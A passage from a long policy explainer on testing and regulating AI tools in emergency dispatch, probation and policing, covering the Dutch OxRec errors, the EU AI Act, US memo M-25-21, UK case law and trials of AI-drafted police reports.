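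The amount of testing an update needs should depend on what it changes, because requiring a full assessment for every small fix would discourage vendors from making them. If an update isn't meant to alter any scores, rerunning the invented test cases is enough. If it only rescales the probabilities, the agency should check calibration on recent cases and confirm that its threshold still reflects the harms it weighed. A retrained model needs a silent trial alongside the old one and approval from the person who approved the original tool.

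That trial should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose that, of 300 cardiac arrests, the old version detected 255 and the new one detected 261. The new version might have found 21 arrests that the old one missed, and missed 15 that the old one found. Chance could easily produce a split like that, so the evidence of improvement is weak. If most of the 15 callers spoke through an interpreter, the update would also have made the service worse for them.

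### Agencies without experts

A police department with 20 officers can't do most of this. The GovAI Coalition's template assigns roles to a chief information officer, a chief AI officer, a legal office and a purchasing office. In a small town, one person may fill all of these roles. The Council on Criminal Justice lists the problem among its unanswered questions and suggests shared review bodies, lists of approved vendors and pooled technical help.

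Public safety agencies in some countries already draw on shared expertise. Police forces in England and Wales can take their test plans to a panel of evaluation specialists at the College of Policing. GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed* reports that a science agency serving Singapore's police and civil defence uses an outside company to test AI before deployment, though the article relies heavily on that company's account.

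Small agencies can share contract terms, software checks and the results of large trials, but each still needs its own silent trial. With few events, the trial won't measure sensitivity precisely, but it can catch gross failures, such as software that fails on the local accent. An agency that can't run a silent trial, or has nobody to interpret the results, should do without the tool. The College of Policing's guidance treats a lack of expertise as a reason to close a project.

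### OxRec and other withdrawals

Large organisations can lack expertise too. Since 2018, the three Dutch probation organisations had used OxRec to estimate the risk that a suspect or offender would commit another crime, and had included the estimate in their advice to prosecutors and judges. They used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan, vaak te* (2026). *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's report on its 2025 investigation, concluded that the software had never calculated the risk correctly.

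The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for everyone else, so prisoners' risks came out too low and other people's too high. They had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. A third error classed people held for less than six months as non-prisoners, but the swap meant that these people still got the right formula.

The model's developers had trained it on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. In a Dutch validation study its AUROC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and its predictions were too high. The developers lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way but never retrained the model. Eleven of the 13 inputs had different definitions in the Netherlands. "Employed", for example, meant paid work in Sweden but included volunteering and looking after children in the Dutch version. The Dutch version also had no way to record a severe mental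 illness, so it treated everyone as if they had none.

The inspectorate simulated the combined effect of these faults. For reoffending of any kind, 14.4% of the simulated cases got a risk category that was too low and 6.7% got one that was too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% were in the wrong category. The simulation covered every possible combination of inputs, so the shares among real people may have differed.

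Checking a few cases by hand would have exposed the swapped formulas in 2018, but nobody did so for seven years, and the probation service had no clear policy for revalidating the tool. Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering* quotes an inspector who says that the organisation lacked the expertise to use such systems responsibly. Staff also had little reason to question the scores, because they had heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

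The inspectorate told the organisations' boards of its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, when the government sent the report to parliament. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that a responsible pause took time to prepare because it affected the daily work of so many staff. The pause was meant to ensure that the advice was reliable and that staff wouldn't have to defend their use of a doubtful tool. Probation officers now rely on a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague checks the result.

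That fallback hardly seems to need seven months of preparation. Northmoor runs one shift a week without its tool, which has some drawbacks but means the service could switch the tool off the same day.

OxRec can return once the probation service has verified all the software, examined whether the inputs for neighbourhood and income discriminate, and made the other improvements. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. Three tools for assessing sex offenders stayed in use because the inspectorate had found no errors in their software. Two of them had not been validated on Dutch offenders, so they would not have passed the retrospective test.

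The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because human judgements can't be reconstructed afterwards. Staff were supposed to form their own judgement first and then use OxRec to check it. If they had recorded their judgement both before and after seeing the score, the service could now find the cases in which a wrong score changed someone's mind.

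The Los Angeles police ended their LASER programme after an inspector general's review, and Essex Police paused live face recognition because of a study it had commissioned. Routine monitoring does not seem to have alerted anyone to the problems in any of the three cases.

Many other tools entered service before either framework existed. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix I* (2026) recommends reviewing these tools, starting with those that influence detention or sentencing, involve surveillance or have already drawn complaints. The agency assesses each tool as if it were new and answers the question, "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" It then records whether it will continue, modify or discontinue the tool, who decided and when the next review is due.

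An agency must shut down a tool that turns out to be prohibited. If the tool is in the "generally avoid" category and no alternative exists, the agency may keep it with maximum safeguards. That exception is too generous, because an agency can nearly always go back to its ordinary procedure, as the Dutch probation service did.

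## What does the law require?

The Council on Criminal Justice's framework is voluntary, and binding rules vary widely by jurisdiction. The European Union has a detailed AI statute, but most of its duties for public-safety tools don't begin until December 2027. The US federal government has firm instructions for its own agencies, but these don't bind state and local agencies, which do most public-safety work. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so its agencies mainly have to follow laws on data protection, equality and human rights.

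### High-risk tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, formally *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists uses that qualify, including:

- classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency crews or deciding their priorities
- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim or an offender, judging the reliability of evidence, or profiling people during a criminal investigation
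- acting as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- helping judges to research and interpret facts and law

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this list to particular kinds of tool. They aren't binding, but they suggest how regulators will read the Act.

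| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Assesses the risk of domestic violence | High-risk |
| Scores the risk of reoffending for a court or probation officer | High-risk |
| Forecasts where burglaries will happen | Not high-risk |
| Detects gunshots | Not high-risk |
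| Forecasts floods or the spread of wildfires | Not high-risk |
| Recommends where to send crews to fight a wildfire | High-risk |

The European Commission's first example closely resembles Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software. Such software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. Transcription is not high-risk because it doesn't classify the call, but that distinction will be hard to apply in practice, since a transcript that highlights "not breathing" may influence a dispatcher as much as an alert would.

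The European Commission excludes crime forecasts about places from the Act's list because the list covers assessments of individual people. This reading is faithful to the text but leaves a serious gap. Patrols sent to the wrong neighbourhood stop and arrest individual people, and place-based forecasts can use the records those patrols produce. Child-protection scores may also fall outside the list, unless they count as tools for deciding who gets an essential public service.

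The draft calls the assessment of domestic-violence risk a "classic example" of high-risk AI. But VioGén may not qualify, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Spain could argue that VioGén isn't AI because it uses fixed rules, although a wrong rating would be just as dangerous either way.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component" for infrastructure. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system that shuts off a leaking gas main would still qualify, while one that plans repair crews' routes to save fuel probably wouldn't.

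### The exemption, and the ban on predicting crime from profiling

A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also have a limited function, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a person's assessment. Software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field on a form would qualify.

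This exemption never covers tools that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Tools that score the risk of reoffending or domestic violence do this, so they remain high-risk however little weight officers give the scores.

The tool's maker decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the tool, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The 2026 amendments removed the requirement to include a short summary of that reasoning in the register. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and defence lawyers will find it harder to spot poor reasoning.

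Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Chicago's "heat list" might well fall under the ban, since it named a man with no violent record, but the police could argue that its use of arrest data exempts it.

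The word "solely" leaves many risk scores lawful. The draft guidelines treat detention on suspicion of a crime as a sufficient link to verifiable facts. Scores for detained suspects, prisoners and people on probation are therefore high-risk but lawful. This makes sense for someone with a conviction, but it gives weaker protection to someone police arrested by mistake.

### What the EU will require of makers and agencies

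The maker of a high-risk tool must test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, using data that suit the place and people the tool is meant for. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is. The tool must keep automatic logs, and its design must let a person understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act specifically mentions that the people overseeing a tool should be aware of automation bias.

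For most uses on the list, the maker checks its own compliance. Only some biometric tools, such as face recognition, may need approval from an outside body. A ministry that builds its own tool has the duties of both a maker and a user.

An agency that uses the tool must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the regulator.

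Public bodies must also assess the tool's effect on people's rights before first using it, unless it is an infrastructure tool. The assessment must cover who will be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the tool and what the agency will do if things go wrong. The assessment resembles Northmoor's scope statement, though the Act doesn't require limits as specific as a 90-minute maximum wait.

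None of these duties requires evidence that a tool improves decisions. Copenhagen's software could meet them with its accuracy figures, even though its trial found no measurable benefit. An agency must appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't have to test whether they catch errors.

### The postponed dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, days before those duties would have begun.

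| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk tools intended for public authorities |

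Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. It advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The 2030 deadline matters most to agencies that already have tools. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period covers a whole type and model of system, so a vendor that sells one copy to a police force in November 2027 could sell identical copies to other forces for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements.

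This gives vendors a reason not to improve old tools. A vendor might put off the kind of retraining that the Swedish ambulance tool needed if it thought a regulator would treat the new version as a significant change. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating which updates count as significant.

Older laws apply in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers ambulance services and most other public bodies, while a separate directive covers police and others who process data to fight crime. Both restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects and require an impact assessment before an agency processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

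### M-25-21 and US federal agencies

In the United States, the main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a memo by Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office. It binds federal agencies such as the FBI. Its risk rules don't apply to intelligence agencies, and none of the memo applies to AI in national security systems.

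An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that many public-safety uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, detecting weapons or violence, and decisions on bail or parole. The list is broader than the EU's in that it covers forecasts about places as well as people.

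The presumption still applies only if the AI output is a principal basis for the decision. If an official decides that a listed use isn't high-impact, the agency must record why and publish a summary.

For high-impact uses, an agency must:

- test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment that compares the tool with existing processes
- monitor performance and harm
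- train operators and check their competence
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the tool another way, for example by giving it cases and examining the answers. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. These checks are better than relying entirely on the vendor, but an internal reviewer may find it awkward to oppose a project that the agency's leaders want.

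Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply, with two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though they must still follow the practices where practicable. The same officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers need a written justification, yearly renewal and a public summary.

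The chief AI officer can grant waivers but also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. That is a conflict of interest, and it would be safer to give the waiver power to somebody whose success doesn't depend on AI adoption.

Each agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. The Federation of American Scientists considers these inventories important for public trust, but they are weak evidence of compliance. An entry can show that an agency claims to have tested a tool without showing how many errors the test found. There seems to be no reliable government-wide figure for how many high-impact uses met the April deadline. Counting waivers wouldn't provide one, because the count would miss any agency that broke the rules without asking for a waiver.

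### State laws that bind courts and police

M-25-21 doesn't apply to county courts or city police departments, but some state laws do. California requires agencies that use a pretrial risk score to validate it at least every three years. They must measure its accuracy and check for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, then publish the validation studies and how much weight each fact gets in the score. This is one of the clearest validation requirements, and it covers simple points-based scores that might not meet a definition of AI.

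Idaho similarly requires the records used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to the public, and it lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. A vendor can't withhold this information by claiming a trade secret.

Washington State requires agencies to publish an accountability report on face recognition software and to test it in realistic conditions before using it for decisions with serious effects. Police there can't use a match as the only basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. That rule alone wouldn't have prevented Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, because police there added a worthless line-up to the match.

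The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing if it wasn't the determining factor. Eric Loomis had objected that the developer's secrecy stopped him from challenging how COMPAS weighed the facts. The court rejected his challenge but required written warnings, including one that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. A warning is a poor substitute for a validation study because a judge who reads it still doesn't know how wrong the score might be.

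### The UK and the Bridges judgment

The most important British case on these tools concerns Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police probably scanned on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force's use of live face recognition had been unlawful. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its data-protection assessment was deficient because it did not recognise this problem.

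The force had also breached the equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never checked, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer wouldn't disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this refusal understandable but held that it didn't relieve the police of their own duty.

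The court didn't find that the software was biased, and it rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. But its judgment means that a British force that buys a risk score can't lawfully just accept the vendor's assurance about bias. The study that Essex Police commissioned is the kind of check the court had in mind. Having "due regard" to discrimination doesn't require a particular level of accuracy or a randomised trial.

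The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened data-protection law by replacing a general restriction on fully automated decisions with broader permission to make them, subject to safeguards. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which would matter to an ambulance service.

People subject to a significant automated decision must be told about it and be able to comment on it, contest it, and get a person to intervene. Police can withhold these safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, and whoever judges this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

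The UK also has a standard form for publishing how a public body uses an algorithm. Government policy requires central departments and many national agencies to use the form, but not police forces, and no statute requires it. Extending the requirement to the police would cost little, and a force could leave out details that would help criminals.

### Does "a human makes the final decision" remove legal duties?

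Human oversight mostly doesn't change what the law requires of a tool. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a tool is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the tool is for. Under M-25-21, a use can likewise be high-impact with or without human oversight. In Bridges, the police pointed out that officers checked every match before stopping anyone. The court didn't accept that this met the equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

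The hardest case is the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision, because a decision that involves a person seems, by definition, not to be fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score while the bank made the decision.

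The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

How far this extends to public safety is uncertain. The court was interpreting the GDPR, so its judgment applies to police only by analogy, through similar wording in the directive that covers them. The court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and even an acceptance rate as high as VioGén's doesn't prove reliance.

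A better test would compare decisions made with and without the tool. Swedish dispatchers usually followed the advice they saw, but they would often have picked the same patient without it. A court that looked only at how often they followed the advice could wrongly conclude that the tool was determining their choices. An agency that runs a randomised pilot would have much stronger evidence of the tool's influence than one that only states that its staff are in charge.

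If SCHUFA applies, the agency may still be able to use the tool, but it would normally need a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. British courts can take the judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

Human involvement can still help an agency avoid M-25-21's duties, because those duties apply only when a tool's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could describe a score as one factor among many. Colorado's social workers treated their score that way, and it still probably reduced injuries to children. A tool can therefore have large effects without being the principal basis for a decision, and a worse tool used the same way could do a lot of harm.

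### Four questions compared

The EU column describes the law once the high-risk duties apply.

| | EU | US federal agencies | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must validate the tool? | Mostly its maker, while the agency monitors it in use | The agency, with a reviewer from its own staff | No general duty, but a public body must look into possible bias |
| Are the results published? | A public register includes a summary of a dispatch centre's rights assessment, but police entries are secret | Lists of uses and summaries of waivers, but not test results | Central government publishes descriptions, and police may choose to |
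| Can an affected person contest a decision? | Yes, if it was fully automated; otherwise they can usually get an explanation | Through human review or appeal "when appropriate", with no right to sue under the memo | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved; otherwise through ordinary complaints, appeals or the courts |
| Who can halt use? | The agency or a regulator | The agency | The agency, the data-protection regulator or a court |

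A right to contest a decision does little to help someone who doesn't know that a tool influenced it. This is a particular problem in dispatch, where a patient who waited an extra hour will rarely learn that software ranked someone else first. Because patients usually can't detect ranking errors, regulators and outside auditors have to look for them.

### Are the rules too weak or too burdensome?

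Businesses and governments have mostly argued that the rules are too burdensome. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that supporters of a delay included more than 110 EU-based businesses, which lobbied for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council accepted that compliance was harder than expected, because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the Act. It is reasonable to object to paying for compliance before the requirements are clear.

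Small agencies have the strongest complaint about the paperwork. A dispatch centre with a handful of managers may need a data-protection assessment, a rights assessment, training records and a register entry for one tool. The Omnibus helps by letting an agency reuse parts of the data-protection assessment in the rights assessment. Delay can also harm the public. If Colorado's estimate is right, a county that spends an extra year on paperwork will have more injured children that year than if it had used the tool.

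But most of that burden comes from documents, and the rules' main weakness is that they require little proof. EU makers mostly certify their own tools, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies that break the rules. M-25-21 gives the public no enforceable rights, and a later administration can replace it as easily as this one replaced the previous memo. Of these rules, only a few state laws require an agency to publish a validation study.

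A better law would require more testing and less description. It could excuse a small agency from writing a long rights assessment if others have already assessed the tool, but require the agency to run a few dozen invented cases through it and publish the results. California's courts already have to publish validation studies, so publication appears feasible.

The Dutch probation service's use of OxRec shows why general laws aren't enough. OxRec used the wrong formulas for seven years, and although data-protection and discrimination law applied throughout, neither led anyone to check the arithmetic. The AI Act's testing duties might have exposed the error, but they might not apply to OxRec until 2030 if it returns to service before December 2027 and isn't redesigned later.

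## Can tools built on general-purpose AI be validated for this work?

General-purpose AI produces text, such as summaries of witness interviews, that is much harder to test than a risk score. Anyone with a calculator could have found OxRec's errors, because each set of facts had one correct score. But an interview summary has no single correct version, since two good officers would write it differently, and it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

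### The case for a pause

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that the usual safety methods depend on how developers build narrow tools. To build a model that predicts reoffending, a developer has to define the task, collect cases with known outcomes and measure the model's errors. An agency with a general-purpose model can skip these steps and write a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language.

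They expect this to cause four problems. The first is that open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness. A summary can get facts wrong, omit evidence or emphasise the wrong things, and how much each fault matters depends on the reader. They cite a study which found that even in programming, where a computer can check results automatically, programs often passed the checks but were unfit for use.

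Bias is also harder to measure, because free text has no error rate to compare between groups. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Relins and Birks cite research in which models that passed standard bias tests still associated race with crime and weapons.

Their third concern is that a model can give fluent reasons for any answer. In experiments they cite, those reasons often did not reflect what had produced the answer. An officer who reads a persuasive explanation may therefore learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

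Finally, a tool that writes analyses may save no time once human review is included. An officer can combine a risk score with other information without recalculating it, but may have to redo a written analysis to find its errors.

Relins and Birks recommend that police guidance treat narrow and general-purpose AI separately, and that agencies choose a narrow tool whenever they can build one. They also recommend pausing operational police use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence about specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when there was enough evidence, and could suspend a tool if its model changed.

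An officer reviewing an AI-generated summary can check a stated fact against a time-stamped recording in seconds. The officer needs to go through the whole recording only to find what the summary has left out.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that each deployment currently has to produce its own evidence under operational conditions. A complete pause would prevent that, so it would need an exception for controlled trials.

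### Confining a model to a fixed output

The strongest reply to Relins and Birks is that an agency can limit the model to a fixed set of answers. Suppose a dispatch centre gives a general-purpose model a call transcript and accepts only one of five answers: cardiac arrest, breathing difficulty, injury, other medical problem or no emergency. Experts can label past calls with the correct category, and the centre can then calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value as it would for a narrow tool. In the Dane County bail data, researchers could compare a language model with the judge because both had to choose between release and cash bail.

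Relins and Birks anticipate this reply, arguing that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose, however narrowly it is presented. They are right that the model itself hasn't changed. But if the surrounding software discards everything except five permitted answers, the centre doesn't need to know how well the model writes poetry or legal advice.

| Problem | Free-text assessment | One of five categories |
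|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is correct | Experts may disagree about content and emphasis | Experts can label most calls |
| Measuring bias | Someone has to compare wording | The centre can compare error rates by group |
| Trusting the model's reasons | They may not reflect its actual basis | The same problem, unless the software omits them |
| Changes in the prompt | Can alter facts, tone and emphasis | Can alter the category |
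| Vendor updates | Can change any of these | Can change the error rates |

The centre can easily miss prompt sensitivity if it checks only overall accuracy. Suppose it runs 1,000 past calls through the model twice, with slightly different wording in the prompt. The model gets 900 calls right with each prompt, but the second prompt corrects 40 errors and introduces 40 new ones. If the new errors are mostly missed cardiac arrests, the rewording has made the tool more dangerous without changing its accuracy. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so the College of Policing advises repeating tests on the same text.

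The centre should therefore approve the model, the prompt and the surrounding software together. As with narrow tools, it needs a locked version and should approve the tool again after an update. That may be harder to arrange with a large AI company, which may update its model for many customers at once. The centre should keep a private set of labelled calls and retest the tool on them after every change.

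A fixed format makes errors easier to count but does not necessarily reduce them. Techdirt describes emails from police in an Indiana town about Form One, which fills in names and addresses on police forms. Officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly. One wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. These complaints come from one department and are relayed by a technology blog, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

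Fixing the category also does not affect the other text the model produces. If the tool adds a note that the caller "sounds intoxicated", the ambulance crew may take the patient less seriously. The centre would have to test the notes too, or block them.

A narrow model may be a better choice than a general-purpose one. As Jorgensen and colleagues point out, classifying incident reports doesn't require generative AI. A centre with thousands of labelled calls can test both kinds of model on the same calls. A general-purpose model is more tempting when a centre has too little data to train a narrow one, but the centre still needs several hundred labelled emergencies to test it.

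### Evidence from emergency call centres

Neither of the two published randomised trials of dispatch tools used a general-purpose model. Tests of language models have mostly used old or simulated calls. Ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues were worried about reliability, but the interviews did not measure it.

The best-documented system in use trains call-takers and is not used on live calls. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes its first six months in Nashville, Tennessee, where 190 people used it in 1,120 training sessions. A language model plays the caller, who might be panicking or speak little English. After the call, the system reports which required steps the trainee completed and which they missed.

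The researchers first gave a language model the whole transcript along with the rules, but this worked badly with long texts. When the combined length grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the success rate of one model, Llama 3.2, fell from 78% to 42%.

They then worked with the centre's experts to translate 1,651 requirements into formal logic. One rule requires the call-taker to ask for the address within a set number of turns, for example three. The language model judges only whether a given remark asks for the address, and ordinary software checks whether that happened in time. Other rules apply only in certain situations. For example, the call-taker must give instructions for chest compressions if the patient isn't breathing normally.

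On 1,244 real calls, this system agreed with expert assessments 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used only a language model. Dividing the task therefore cut disagreement by more than half. It also lets a supervisor trace a wrong result to a particular rule or remark.

Chen and Ma's claim that the design gives "verifiable correctness guarantees" is too strong. The logic guarantees a correct conclusion only if the language model has interpreted each remark correctly. If the model mistakes "What's the address of your doctor?" for a question about where the emergency is, the software will correctly apply the rule to false information.

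Trainees' complaints provide some further evidence about errors. Reviewers attributed 28% of the errors trainees reported to the trainees themselves. Chen and Ma sensibly treat this as a warning against changing the system after every complaint, but reviewers did not attribute the other 72% to trainees. The study covers one agency and doesn't show whether trainees handle real calls better afterwards.

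Nashville's method would suit other procedural checks, such as whether a call-taker confirmed an address. It is much less suited to judging whether a frightened caller is hiding something, because nobody can write a rule for that.

Automated non-emergency lines have even less evidence to support them. Several American agencies are piloting them, but there seems to be no published count of the emergencies they fail to pass to a person. This error matters most because people sometimes call a non-emergency line when someone is in danger. If one call in 200 is an emergency, showing that the system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies would take about 60,000 calls, even if it missed none. An agency should also check whether callers the system handled rang the emergency number soon afterwards.

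### Do AI-drafted police reports save time?

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, drafts a report from the audio, but not the video, of an officer's body camera. The officer then edits and signs the report. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, departments encourage officers to narrate what is happening as they work, because software like this can't describe what the video shows.

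The claimed time savings are large. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, took an average of eight minutes to write a report with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, a saving of 65%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon advertises an 82% saving for the same department, and that one researcher doubted this figure because it came from officers' own estimates.

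That researcher, Ian Adams, tested the claim in a randomised trial of 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *No man's hand*). Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* summarises the results. Across 755 reports, the software produced no statistically significant saving in writing time, and further analysis of more than 6,000 reports supported this finding. The trial doesn't rule out a small saving, but it would very likely have detected a cut from 23 minutes to eight. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, found no saving either, according to EFF, a digital-rights group critical of the software.

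Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a British pilot of ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements and other documents. ADA added an average of 18.5 minutes of work per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. Yet most of the officers they interviewed who had used it thought it made preparing statements faster. An agency should therefore time the whole job, including checks and corrections, instead of asking officers how long it took.

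The Hertfordshire comparison wasn't randomised, and it covered a first version that the developers were still changing. The tool also had benefits that the timings didn't capture. Officers could listen to the victim without typing, which especially helped one officer with dyslexia.

### Errors and audit trails

ADA's early error log included several invented details. One statement gave a woman average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her. Another said a man had a known history of violence, which was not in the interview. A third added that the weather was clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view. A defence lawyer who discovered that the witness never said this could use it to discredit the rest of the statement. Invented details became easier to prevent as the pilot went on, but interviewees said omissions were common.

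The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted reports, describes a blind review of Draft One. Ninety-two experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with the software. The supervisors couldn't tell which reports those were. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), but their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably.

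The evidence for this result is weaker than it seems. The supervisors rated five qualities, so even if the software made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one result this extreme could be as high as 18%. They also rated how accurate the reports seemed, without checking them against the recordings. The review still gives an agency good reason to doubt claims that the software improves quality.

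Until recently, a police department could have trouble investigating such errors. EFF found that when an officer copied a Draft One draft into a report and closed the window, the draft disappeared, so nobody could tell which words came from the software and which from the officer.

California addressed this with SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes it as the first state law in the US to require police to disclose their use of generative AI in reports. The rules, now in section 13663 of the California Penal Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under them:

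- the report must name the AI program and prominently state that AI helped to write it
- the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true
- the agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report
- an audit trail must identify who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on
- the vendor may not sell or share the agency's data, though it may access what the AI has processed to improve accuracy or reduce bias

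Keeping the first draft is the most useful requirement, because it lets an agency measure how well officers check the software's work. Suppose auditors compare 200 drafts and final reports with the recordings. If they find 60 serious errors in the drafts and 36 of those remain in the signed reports, officers caught 40%. An agency can't learn this from signatures alone, and automation bias may make officers less careful after dozens of good drafts.

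SB 524 doesn't require anyone to test the software's accuracy before use, and its audit trail doesn't have to record the model version or the prompt. The law also applies only to software that drafts report narratives, so a tool that summarises a case file for a detective probably isn't covered.

Police1 reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, announced in September 2024 that it would not accept AI-assisted narratives, and that Connecticut's prosecutors have imposed a moratorium. Utah requires disclosure and a certificate of review. A police chief should ask the local prosecutor before buying the software, since it saves no time if the officer has to write the report again.

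Most American departments can't run a careful test themselves. About three-quarters of them have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. A state could audit drafts from many departments together, and California already has the records to do this because of SB 524.

### Testing for omissions as well as inventions

Errors in a police report can affect later decisions in a case. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that the report is often the only official record of an incident and influences decisions about detention and plea bargains. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that an omission or addition could make a strong case look weak, or the reverse.

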